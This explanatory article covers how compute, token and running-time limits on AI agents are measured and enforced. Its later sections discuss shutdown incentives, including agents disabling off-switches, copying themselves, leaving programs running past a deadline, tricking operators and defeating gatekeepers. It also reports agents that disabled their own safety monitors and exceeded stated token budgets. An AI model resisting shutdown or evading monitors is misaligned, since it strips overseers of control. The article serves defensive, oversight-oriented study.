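# Externally measured limits on the compute and running time of AI agents, and how they can be verified

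## What is an externally measured limit, and what can it count?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a prompt, calls a tool (such as a web search or a computer command), receives the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the loop in roughly this way in the documentation for its agent software. The loop may run for a minute or for days, and every round uses computing that somebody pays for. People who run agents therefore limit the hours, tokens or dollars an agent can use. An externally measured limit is one where a clock or meter outside the agent tracks that use.

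*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents work for as long as they are asked to, such as one hour. The agents work in a container, a closed software environment that holds the files and tools for the task. A supervisor program outside the container starts a timer when it delivers the task and stops it when the agent's session ends. The timer is monotonic, which means that it only moves forward and that changes to the date and time do not affect it. An agent can look up the time from inside the container, but it cannot see or change the supervisor's record of its runtime. If an agent told to work for an hour quits after ten minutes and reports an hour of work, the record still shows ten minutes.

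The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and can stop it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out test tasks and records what happens. A run is one continuous execution of an agent on a task. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and is responsible for it. A verifier is another party, such as a regulator or a customer, who wants evidence that the operator kept to the limit. Often there is also a provider, a company that serves the model over a network and bills for its use. In AgentTime, the researchers were the operators and also measured the runtimes, so readers have to trust their measurements.

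### Three properties of a limit

The one-hour instruction is only a request. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not stop the agent at 60 minutes or send it back to work if it quit early. They did set a cutoff, hidden from the agent, at twice the longest duration they requested for the task, so a task with a longest request of four hours had a cutoff at eight hours. This cutoff is a hard limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a formal scheme for bounding what agents may consume, takes the distinction between hard and soft constraints from the theory of real-time computing. Breaking a hard constraint ends the work, while breaking a soft one allows it to continue in a reduced form.

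A limit can be counted outside the agent without being a hard limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the provider's servers keep and insert into the conversation so that the model can pace itself. The documentation calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic does enforce a separate limit, max_tokens, but it applies to a single response rather than the whole run. A fully external limit must be both counted and enforced by something that the agent cannot read from, write to or switch off.

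An operator may be able to raise a spending cap at will, even when the hosting platform counts the spending and enforces the cap. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrated a cap on Anthropic's hosting platform by giving an agent ten cents to research a market report. The platform enforces the cap between model requests, so the request that exceeded it ran to completion and the session stopped at 12 cents. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars with one command, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

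A non-discretionary limit is fixed before the run, and nobody taking part in the run may extend it. This is the most demanding of the properties because the operator usually controls the harness. AgentTime set its own cutoff in advance and could presumably have changed it. Even when the stated number of hours is the same, a verifier has reason to care whether the operator is unable to extend the run or is only bound by a rule against doing so.

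### The units

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and stop, including waiting. It is the easiest quantity to observe, since a verifier can measure it by seeing only the first and last messages of a run. Ye and Tan use it to define their time constraint: a run that starts at time t₀ with duration τ may continue while t − t₀ ≤ τ, and a deadline such as five o'clock is t₀ + τ. But wall-clock time doesn't show what happened during the run. A run can last two hours whether the model is fast or slow, whether one copy runs or fifty run in parallel, and even if the agent is idle for most of it.

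Active time is wall-clock time minus any pauses the rules exclude. Only someone who can see the pauses can calculate it, which in practice means the provider or whoever runs the harness. For instance, the platform reported 13.7 active seconds for Avilla's session when it hit the ten-cent cap. The unit is weak because it misses work done during a pause and depends on what counts as a pause.

Processor time is the time a processor spends executing a program, summed over its cores, so four cores working for 15 minutes use one processor-hour. The machine's operating system keeps this count, and Ye and Tan include seconds of compute time among their budgets. When an agent calls a hosted model, the local count excludes the model's computation, which runs on the provider's chips while the local processor sits nearly idle. Processor time does include the work of the agent's tools, such as a long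 simulation, which most of the other units miss.

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The owner of the chips can observe how many accelerator-hours are used, and so can an operator who rents whole chips. An operator who buys tokens from a provider generally cannot, because the provider serves many customers on the same chips at once. Accelerator-hours also don't account for how powerful a chip is or how heavily it is used. A new chip can do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one.

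Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the most direct measure of the amount of computing. Outsiders can't measure the FLOP a hosted model uses, so they calculate it. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives the usual rule of about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model generates. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and in many models only some of them are active for any one token. The parameter count is often a guess. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Epoch AI put the total between 100 and 400 billion, took the high end, and assumed that a quarter were active, which gave 100 billion active parameters. The low end would have given 25 billion. A figure for generated tokens also leaves out the computing used to read prompts and run tools. A later section discusses the harder problem of whether an outsider can check an operator's declared total.

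Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of a word on average in OpenAI's models. The provider counts them for billing, and the operator sees the counts. Two correct counts of the same run can differ, depending on whether they include repeated text. Anthropic's documentation of task budgets gives the example of an agent that audits code in three rounds. It generates 5,000, then 4,000, then 6,000 tokens, and between rounds it reads tool results of 2,800 and 1,200 tokens. The operator's program resends the whole conversation each round, sending about 20,820 input tokens in total. Anthropic's countdown includes each piece of text only once and falls by 19,000.

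The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes further rules for counting tokens that an operator can choose in Inspect. The default counts all tokens, input and output together, which comes to about 35,800 for the same three rounds. Counting only output would give 15,000, and a formula that weights input at one tenth would give about 17,100. Of the four rules, only the default would have stopped this agent at a limit of 20,000 tokens. None of the four accounts for how large the model is or how long its tools run.

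The harness can count an agent's actions, and a verifier can repeat the count from a transcript (the full record of a run), so long as the transcript is genuine. Inspect separates turns (one generation by the model) from messages, since one turn often produces several messages. It counts a request that fails and then succeeds on the retry as a single turn. But an action count doesn't measure how much compute or time the actions use, because reading a ten-line file and starting a program that runs all night each count as one action.

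A limit can also count money, which is what the operator notices first. Avilla's cap prices the model's tokens at public list prices and adds up every thread of a session, including subagents, the helpers that an agent can start. It ignores negotiated discounts, so anyone with the usage figures and the price list can reproduce the total. The cap covers only the model's tokens. Inspect's cost limit likewise leaves out the calls that a built-in monitor makes while watching the agent, so the recorded cost can exceed the limit. Cost also depends on things that have little to do with work, such as how long an agent waits between calls. Providers keep a recently read prompt in a cache and charge less for reading it again. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* warns that when the gaps between calls outlast the cache, five minutes in Anthropic's case, every request becomes more expensive.

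### A two-hour run in several units

Take a run that lasts two hours on the clock, 40 minutes of them waiting, perhaps for a free place on the provider's servers. The other 80 minutes are 4,800 seconds. Assume that the model generates text throughout them at 60 output tokens a second, and that it has 100 billion active parameters. Then:

- 4,800 seconds × 60 tokens per second = 288,000 output tokens
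- 288,000 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion parameters ≈ 5.8 × 10^16 FLOP

At its peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second, a recent AI chip could in principle perform about 6 × 10^16 operations in one minute. Chips that generate text run far below their peak and serve many conversations at once, so nobody can convert a FLOP count into accelerator-hours without knowing how the provider arranges its servers.

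Now suppose the provider doubles the serving speed and changes nothing else. This doesn't require a new model. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second, with no change in capabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the models that support it.

| | 60 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s | 150 tokens/s (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
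| Active time | 80 min | 80 min | 80 min |
| Output tokens | 288,000 | 576,000 | 720,000 |
| FLOP | 5.8 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^17 |

At double speed, an agent can do twice the work in the same two hours, and neither the wall-clock figure nor the active one shows the difference. An agent that needs 288,000 tokens for its task would now finish in 80 minutes, including waiting. Anyone who chose two hours to limit the amount of work would have to revise the limit every time the servers got faster.

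A money limit can have the opposite effect, allowing fewer tokens when the model runs faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that when fast mode launched for Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $150 per million output tokens for shorter prompts, compared with $25 at standard speed. Excluding input costs, $7.20 bought 288,000 output tokens at standard speed and 48,000 in fast mode. Anthropic has since changed its prices but still charges separately for fast mode.

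One response is to impose several units at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, capped each attempt at a task in output tokens, model calls, tool calls and wall-clock time together, and reported the cost in dollars besides. A single attempt at an agent task, for example, could use up to 393,216 output tokens. They stress that such caps are maximum allowances and that an agent may use much less. In Ye and Tan's scheme the run ends as soon as any one budget runs out, and a single number tracks how close it is:

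utilization(t) = max( (t − t₀)/τ , maxᵢ cᵢ(t)/bᵢ )

Here cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has consumed by time t, and bᵢ is the budget for it. Suppose the two-hour run also has a cap of 500,000 output tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the agent has used 58% of its token budget when the two hours are up, so the time limit ends the run. At 120 tokens a second, it runs out of tokens after about 69 minutes of generating, before it reaches the time limit. The combined limit bounds the work at either speed, which the time limit alone did not do. However, the operator now has to choose a sensible number for each unit, and a verifier has to trust several meters.

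### Which minutes count

*SciExam for ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve agents six hours each to build a mathematical model of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The limit is 21,600 seconds of eligible time, which is wall-clock time minus credited pauses. While the agent develops its model, the harness credits a pause in two situations. If the provider reports that the operator's usage quota has run out and states when it will reset, the clock stops for the stated delay, at most 12 times in a run. If the service fails for a while, the clock stops for at most 600 seconds per failure. The clock keeps running if an error reports too many requests but gives no reset time. Credited pauses can total at most six hours, and the whole run can last at most 18 hours of wall-clock time.

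The credits were meant to let all twelve systems be compared over the same amount of working time, since an agent on a busy service would otherwise have had less. But the rules make an agent's allowance depend on how its provider words an error message. A run whose accounting works as described should never get near the 18-hour cap, because six hours of eligible time and six of credited pauses make only twelve. The cap seems to be there in case the accounting fails, which is a sensible precaution when the inner clock can stop and start.

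Inspect lets an operator set a time limit, which counts all elapsed time, and a working limit, which excludes waiting. Waiting includes time in a queue for the model, failed requests and the delays before retries, the time a person or another model takes to approve a tool call, and the time a person takes to answer a question. The operator's own code can also mark time as waiting, but an agent's code in the sandbox cannot. If one part of an agent waits while another is running a model request or a command, that time generally counts as working. Inspect counts overlapping waits only once.

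UK AISI acknowledges that background programs, and commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own, can continue during a wait without counting toward working time. The measured working time can therefore be too low, and a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI tells operators to always set a limit on clock time as well, and the example in its documentation combines a working limit of ten minutes with a clock limit of thirty.

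These two sets of rules can give different answers for the same run. Suppose the 40 minutes of waiting in the two-hour example consist of 15 minutes for an exhausted quota with a stated reset time, 10 minutes of rate-limit errors without one, and 15 minutes while a person decided whether to approve a command. If nothing else was running during those periods, Inspect would subtract all 40 minutes and record 80 minutes of work. SciExam's rules would subtract only the quota pause, giving 105 minutes. A declared limit in active time is therefore hard for a verifier to interpret without a list of the pauses it excludes.

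### The machines behind the clock

Agents can do very different amounts of work in the same running time. In SciExam, GPT-6 Astra made 432 model calls in six hours and used 42.7 million prompt tokens, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made 3,429 calls and used 487.3 million in the same time. Most of those tokens came from the providers' caches. Among the six systems billed by use, the cost ranged from $2.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $132.37 for Qwen3-Max, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced by far the better model of El Niño. Serving speed explains only part of such differences. Some models reason for a long time before each call while others make many quick calls, and every agent ran inside a particular harness with its own settings.

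The best evidence for the effect of the machine alone comes from an experiment that kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six settings for the container's resources. In the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and in the loosest there was no ceiling. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a ceiling than under strict enforcement.

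The extra resources mostly prevented crashes at first, then let agents use methods that tighter settings had ruled out. Up to about three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large set of standard Python packages, and on a small machine the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

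A second experiment, on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, found a smaller effect. Scores differed by 1.54 points between the baseline memory and five times as much, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Some of that difference could be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a version of the same benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Ten attempts per problem average out much of this variation, but 1.54 points is still small by comparison, so the Terminal-Bench result is stronger evidence. Both experiments varied the machine's size, not its speed, so they apply to serving speed only by analogy.

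Anthropic's only evidence about speed itself is an informal observation that its pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's replies take longer to arrive when traffic is heavy. It has not measured the effect. A provider can protect its own tests by reserving hardware for them, but an outside evaluator cannot easily do so. An agent that the evaluator gives two hours may therefore get a different amount of work done in the afternoon than at night.

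## What does a fixed limit protect against?

The same two hours can hold very different amounts of work, but a fixed limit still caps what an agent can waste while nobody is watching. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop at six on Friday evening and its operator notices at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. At 60 output tokens a second and $25 per million output tokens, the speed and standard price in the earlier examples, the loop costs $5.40 an hour, or about $340 over the weekend. With a two-hour limit it costs at most $10.80. If r is the highest rate of loss, T the limit and D the time until somebody notices and stops the agent, then

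loss ≤ r × min(T, D)

The limit therefore helps only when it is shorter than the time people take to notice a problem, so it is most useful for runs that nobody watches. The same is true for damage that builds up gradually, such as unwanted emails. Ordinary computing has similar safeguards, such as timeouts and the "gas" budget that limits the computation of every transaction on the Ethereum blockchain (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*).

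This is the most secure argument for a limit because it holds whatever the agent is trying to do. But a time limit does not cap the rate r, and fifty copies of the looping agent would cost $540 in the same two hours. No practical limit is short enough to prevent harm that takes only seconds, such as deleting a database or sending out a confidential file. A hard stop can also cause damage, for example if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving records between systems.

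### Agents with a reason to resist

A known end might also change what an agent has reason to do. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on decision theory and AI, describes how future agents might avoid shutdown by disabling their off-switches, making threats, or copying themselves to new servers. Many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it is better able to achieve them if it is still running.

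The strength of an agent's reason to avoid shutdown depends on how far into the future its goals reach. In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent by giving it numerical rewards. The usual theory assumes that the agent maximizes its total future reward, with no end date and later rewards counting somewhat less. For such an agent, even a tiny chance of shutdown can matter more than the task at hand, because it threatens all the reward the agent could get afterwards. If the rewards end after ten minutes, the agent has at most ten minutes of reward to protect, so it gains nothing by starting a takeover that needs a day.

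Designers can go further and write a reward that makes the agent prefer to be off by the deadline. Let the task last τ steps, with a reward between r_min and r_max at each step. If the agent has not shut down by the end, it pays

penalty = C × τ × (r_max − r_min), with C greater than 1

If a task has 600 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and C = 100, the penalty is 60,000, while the whole task is worth at most 600. An agent with a 2% chance of still running at the deadline has an expected penalty of 1,200, so it would do better to earn nothing and be sure of shutting down. In general, an agent that maximizes its expected reward will shut down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, provided some course of action guarantees shutdown. It also has no reason to tamper with its own clock, because doing so would only lead to the penalty, which is a bad outcome by its present goals.

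Assuming that shutdown can be certain is a strong assumption, because a careful reasoner would always allow some chance that its clock is wrong or the shutdown has failed. An agent that finishes its task early could then spend the remaining time making shutdown more certain, perhaps by leaving another program behind to check. In the example above, cutting the chance of a failed shutdown from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth 54 units of reward, about a tenth of the reward for the task. If the designers raise C to 10,000 to be safer, the same improvement is worth 5,400 units, nine times the reward for the task. So a harsher penalty also gives the agent more reason to take elaborate precautions.

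The agent may still resist an operator who wants to stop it early. Suppose it has two hours, earns reward in proportion to the time it works, and would lose everything if somebody interrupted it. Spending 15 minutes securing itself against interruption is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of interruption is above 12.5%. A shutdown timer is therefore much weaker than an off-switch that the agent accepts at any moment.

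Short-term goals can also give an agent reasons to seek lasting power. Someone with longer plans might offer the agent help now in exchange for resources later. An agent whose task is to imitate people may also imitate their long-term planning. An agent could also create a helper with no deadline. A reward that ends at a certain time does not by itself discourage this.

The biggest difficulty in applying the argument to language models is that an external clock ends the run but not the agent's goals. Designers can write a reward that stops after two hours, but training may produce an agent that pursues something else, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. If an agent with a two-hour limit cares whether a company is using its software next year, the limit gives it a reason to hurry and to leave something running afterward. The incentive argument therefore supports a fixed limit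 only if the agent's goals end at the same time, which no clock or meter can show.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design in which the agent's goals end with each episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of zero for any remaining steps. A time limit also keeps an episode from lasting forever.

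At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, the agent chooses its actions to maximize

expected value of r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

which is the reward it can still earn in that episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize. Gaining power outside the room would therefore not help it.

The operator still leaves with whatever the agent wrote, and that text can affect the world for years. The design removes the agent's reason to aim for such effects but does not prevent them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this a tolerable failure because the operator can learn from it and try again, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against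 a proposal. That seems reasonable when people check an answer before relying on it, but less so for an engineering design with a flaw that appears ten years later.

The agent also has to learn that it gains nothing by affecting the outside world. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number the operator gives, and that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. If the second were true, the agent might benefit from tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues steer the agent away from the second hypothesis by making it favour models of the world that need little working memory during an episode. A model with ℓ cells of such memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells make a model's starting weight 1,024 times smaller.

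The safety theorem assumes that an accurate model needs more memory if it tracks how the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not bound the number of episodes this takes, so it gives no assurance about the early ones. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

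In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offer some preliminary evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten standard control problems, they looked up the smallest neural network used by an agent that scored above the median. Larger environments mostly went with larger networks. The network's width was 8 for a problem with three variables and 1,600 for one with 24. But it was only 400 for another problem with 24 variables, and it was 20 for one with two. The comparison is also between unrelated problems, while the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room.

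The time limit matters less in this design than making all the rewards final before anything leaves the room. Most useful agents today don't meet that condition, since an agent with web access affects the outside world throughout its run. If a customer rates the work a week later and the agent is pursuing a high rating, its goal depends on what happens after the run ends, however strictly the operator enforces the two-hour limit.

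### Shutdown as the goal

A more unusual idea is to give the AI the primary goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as its second choice. Conitzer develops this idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, using two nested sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what the AI can reach) with the off-switch between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but they make the inner one deliberately weak so that any AI with dangerous capabilities can break out and switch itself off. For example, they could set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would then visit the page and shut itself down. An AI too weak to escape would do its assigned work instead.

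Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It requires four conditions for every dangerous level of capability:

- Some lower level of capability is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- The developers test an AI between those two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they try a stronger one.
- That AI does break out immediately and press the button.
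- The developers then stop making stronger AIs.

The proof is easy once these conditions hold, but Conitzer calls them rather strong. The developers have to anticipate every dangerous capability, and capabilities must not jump so far that no intermediate AI is tested. An AI trained to complete every task might finish its secondary task before shutting down, or it might first build other AIs to make sure that it stays off. The last condition depends on people, and a company under competitive pressure could respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on.

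There are also practical objections. The AI may waste time trying to escape, although Conitzer thinks designers can make giving up soon its best option. Worse, people may depend on a system for years before it finds the way to its off-switch.

A clock stops an AI after a set time regardless of its capabilities, while this safety valve depends on them. Using both could cause a problem in one version of the proposal, where the operators promise to shut the AI down in return for good work. If a clock will shut it down in two hours anyway, the promise gives it little incentive unless it also wants to be shut down sooner.

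### Predicting what a run will do

A deadline also makes it possible to answer some questions about a program before letting it run. Suppose a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI and must decide whether each will ever perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe, which is Pérez-Acle's example. Without a deadline, no procedure can get every program right. One program might go through the even numbers above two, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. Watching it run for a million steps does not settle whether it will open the safe later.

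With a deadline of T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. In theory, a memory limit would also let the gatekeeper find out, because a program with m bits of memory must stop or repeat itself within 2^m steps. But with just 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A two-hour deadline at that speed is about 7 × 10^12 steps.

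Pérez-Acle proves that if a gatekeeper has to be right every time, it can't answer much sooner than it could by running the program, even if it reads the code. The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the gatekeeper and can refer to its own code. The program runs the copy on itself to get the gatekeeper's prediction of whether it will open the safe before the deadline. It then does the opposite, opening the safe if the verdict is "safe" and doing nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The gatekeeper is therefore wrong whenever its verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it. A gatekeeper that is always right must take so long over this program that the deadline passes before the program can act.

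On a machine that can simulate other programs efficiently, this gives

c × (t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here t is the time the gatekeeper takes on this program, and ℓ is the length of its input, which is tiny compared with T. The constant c depends on the gatekeeper and accounts for the time needed to simulate it, while c₀ is a fixed overhead. For long deadlines, doubling T roughly doubles the minimum time the gatekeeper needs, although the program gets only about one bit longer.

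Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight gatekeepers with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full period was always right. When a gatekeeper stopped halfway, the program waited for the verdict and then opened the safe at step T/2 + 3.

Programs written to defeat a gatekeeper are unlikely to arise by chance. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs of the greatest length tested, an 8-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none at any length tested. These figures don't measure how often an agent would write a program that defeats a gatekeeper, especially an agent trying to get past a check. The theorem also allows a fast gatekeeper that rejects any program it can't confirm is safe, though this would reject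 some safe programs.

A deadline helps less with a whole agent run than the theorem suggests. The theorem concerns fixed programs with known inputs, while an agent's actions also depend on web pages, people and chance, so a rehearsal may not match the real run. A deadline does set a known period during which a monitor has to watch the agent and block forbidden actions, but it gives no assurance about later effects. Under the bounded rule, a program that would open the safe at step T + 1 counts as safe, which is right only if the clock stops the program and everything it has started. A one-hour limit also does not rule out a harm that takes ten minutes.

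### An hour holds more each year

How much harm or useful work an AI agent can do in an hour depends on the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

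The length of a task is the time it takes a human expert, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for 16 hours. It might do the task in forty minutes or in two days. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how the estimate works. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, and then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

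probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The agent's running time does not appear in it. The level of reliability matters a great deal, too. If k were 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours.

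The figure for Mythos Preview is very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for some recent models by up to 20%. All the tasks are software tasks, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work. Even the bottom of the interval is more than eight times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released only about thirteen months before METR tested Mythos Preview.

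To see what this means for a fixed limit, assume as a simplification that an agent works s times as fast as a human expert and can handle tasks up to its horizon h. The longest task it can complete within a limit T, measured in human time, is then

min(h, s × T)

Suppose the limit is one hour and the agent works four times as fast as the expert. If the agent's horizon is one hour, the longest task it can complete would take the expert an hour, and the agent finishes it in 15 minutes. If its horizon is 16 hours, it can use the full hour to complete a task that would take the expert four hours. The same limit now allows a task four times as long. An operator who chose one hour because little could go wrong in that time would need to reconsider the choice with each new model.

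## How is a limit enforced from outside the agent?

Operators usually enforce a two-hour limit with a supervisor outside the container, like the one that timed the agents in AgentTime. Just before handing over the task, the supervisor reads its monotonic clock. If the reading is 86,400 seconds, it adds 7,200 and stores a deadline of 93,600. The supervisor doesn't have to interpret what the agent does while it works. At 93,570 it signals the agent's programs to close, which gives them 30 seconds to save their files. At 93,600 it ends everything still running and cancels the agent's access keys. The 30 seconds must count toward the two hours, because otherwise the real limit is two hours and 30 seconds.

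The supervisor stores the deadline in its own memory, where the agent cannot reach it. At the deadline, the supervisor ends the model's loop and any other programs the agent may have started, such as a long simulation, which would otherwise keep running. Because a program can detach itself from the process group it started in, ending the whole container is safest.

The supervisor cancels the keys because the agent may have started jobs on other machines. A job on a rented server keeps running after the container ends, and it can keep calling the model and spending money as long as its keys work. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Keys that expire at the deadline are safer still because they stop working even if the supervisor has crashed.

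The supervisor also has to run under an account that the agent cannot use. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring software they could access during internal coding jobs (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)).

Telling the agent to stop after two hours cannot replace external enforcement, because the instruction works only if the agent follows it, and the operator needs the limit most when the agent does not. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded a token budget stated in the prompt when the budget was tight.

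### Checking between actions and interrupting them

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to check it before each action. The harness already handles every model request and tool call, so it can compare the clock with the deadline and stop the run if the deadline has passed. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan surveyed offer a timeout and a cap on the number of rounds.

A check between actions cannot stop an action that has already begun. If an agent starts a 40-minute simulation one minute before its two hours are up, the next check comes 39 minutes late. A timeout on each action limits this overrun. If no action can last longer than d, a run with time limit T ends before T + d, so a two-hour run with a ten-minute timeout on each command ends within two hours and ten minutes.

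AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* that operators set timeouts on the infrastructure that carries out tool calls as well as on the agent, because an agent may sit idle without detecting that an external system has stalled.

A supervisor with its own timer can interrupt an action at the deadline, so it doesn't need to allow for d. But any hard stop can leave work half finished.

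Stopping an agent at a token limit is also harder than stopping it at a time limit. A clock can be read at any moment, but Ye and Tan note that the full token count of a model call is generally available only after the call returns. Some providers now report a running count while the model generates text, but Ye and Tan say that providers would still have to let customers cancel a reply partway and reserve tokens in advance before anyone could enforce a budget within a single call.

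### How far a run can exceed its budget

Suppose that one agent has a budget of L tokens, that no call can use more than c, and that the harness reads the meter only between calls. It allows another call as long as the total so far, s, is below L. The last call can therefore start when s is L − 1, and it adds at most c:

final total ≤ (L − 1) + c < L + c

If a harness checks the total only between calls, an agent with a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and calls of up to 32,000 can reach 1,031,999, about 3% over. The maximum excess depends on the size of the largest call, not the length of the run, so it matters most when the budget is small or the calls are large. On app-workflow tasks, Yang and colleagues let an agent use up to 131,072 of its 393,216 output tokens in a single turn. Their rules keep the total within the budget, but if a harness checked only between turns, the same agent could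 reach 524,287 tokens, about a third more than its allowance.

The harness can remove the excess by reserving the maximum cost of each call before making it. It can count the input in advance, because it has the text it is about to send, and it can set a maximum for the output. If q is the sum of the two, the rule becomes:

make the call only if s + q ≤ L

The total then cannot exceed L, as long as the provider respects the output maximum. After the call, the harness records the amount the call used and releases the rest of the reservation.

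Reservation can end a run even when enough tokens remain for the next call. With a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and a reservation of 32,000 for every call, the harness refuses the next call once the total passes 968,000, even if that call would have used only 2,000.

| Budget | Largest call | Highest possible total, checking between calls | Lowest total at which reservation can end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
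| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,031,999 | 968,001 |
| 393,216 | 131,072 | 524,287 | 262,145 |

An operator who wants a job to finish must therefore set a budget larger than the job will use. Suppose a job makes three calls that use 5,000, 6,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the harness reserves 20,000 for each. The job uses only 15,000 tokens in total, but it needs a budget of at least 31,000, because the agent has already used 11,000 when the harness reserves 20,000 for the third call.

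The operator could waste less by lowering the output maximum on the last call to the number of tokens remaining. But the model might then reach that maximum in the middle of an answer or a command, and the tokens spent on it would be wasted anyway.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan cite a reported incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team found out when it received a $47,000 bill. The system had no spending limit, no stopping condition and no live monitoring of costs.

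The Agent Contracts design has two layers. The soft layer shows the agent how much of its budget remains so that it can pace itself. The hard layer is a monitor outside the agent that adds up consumption after each action and halts the run when any budget is used up.

They tested the layers together. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote Python code for 70 programming problems, and another tested the code and either approved it or asked for a revision. With a contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and could see how much of each remained. Without one, the agents had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to reliably detect a real loss of that size.

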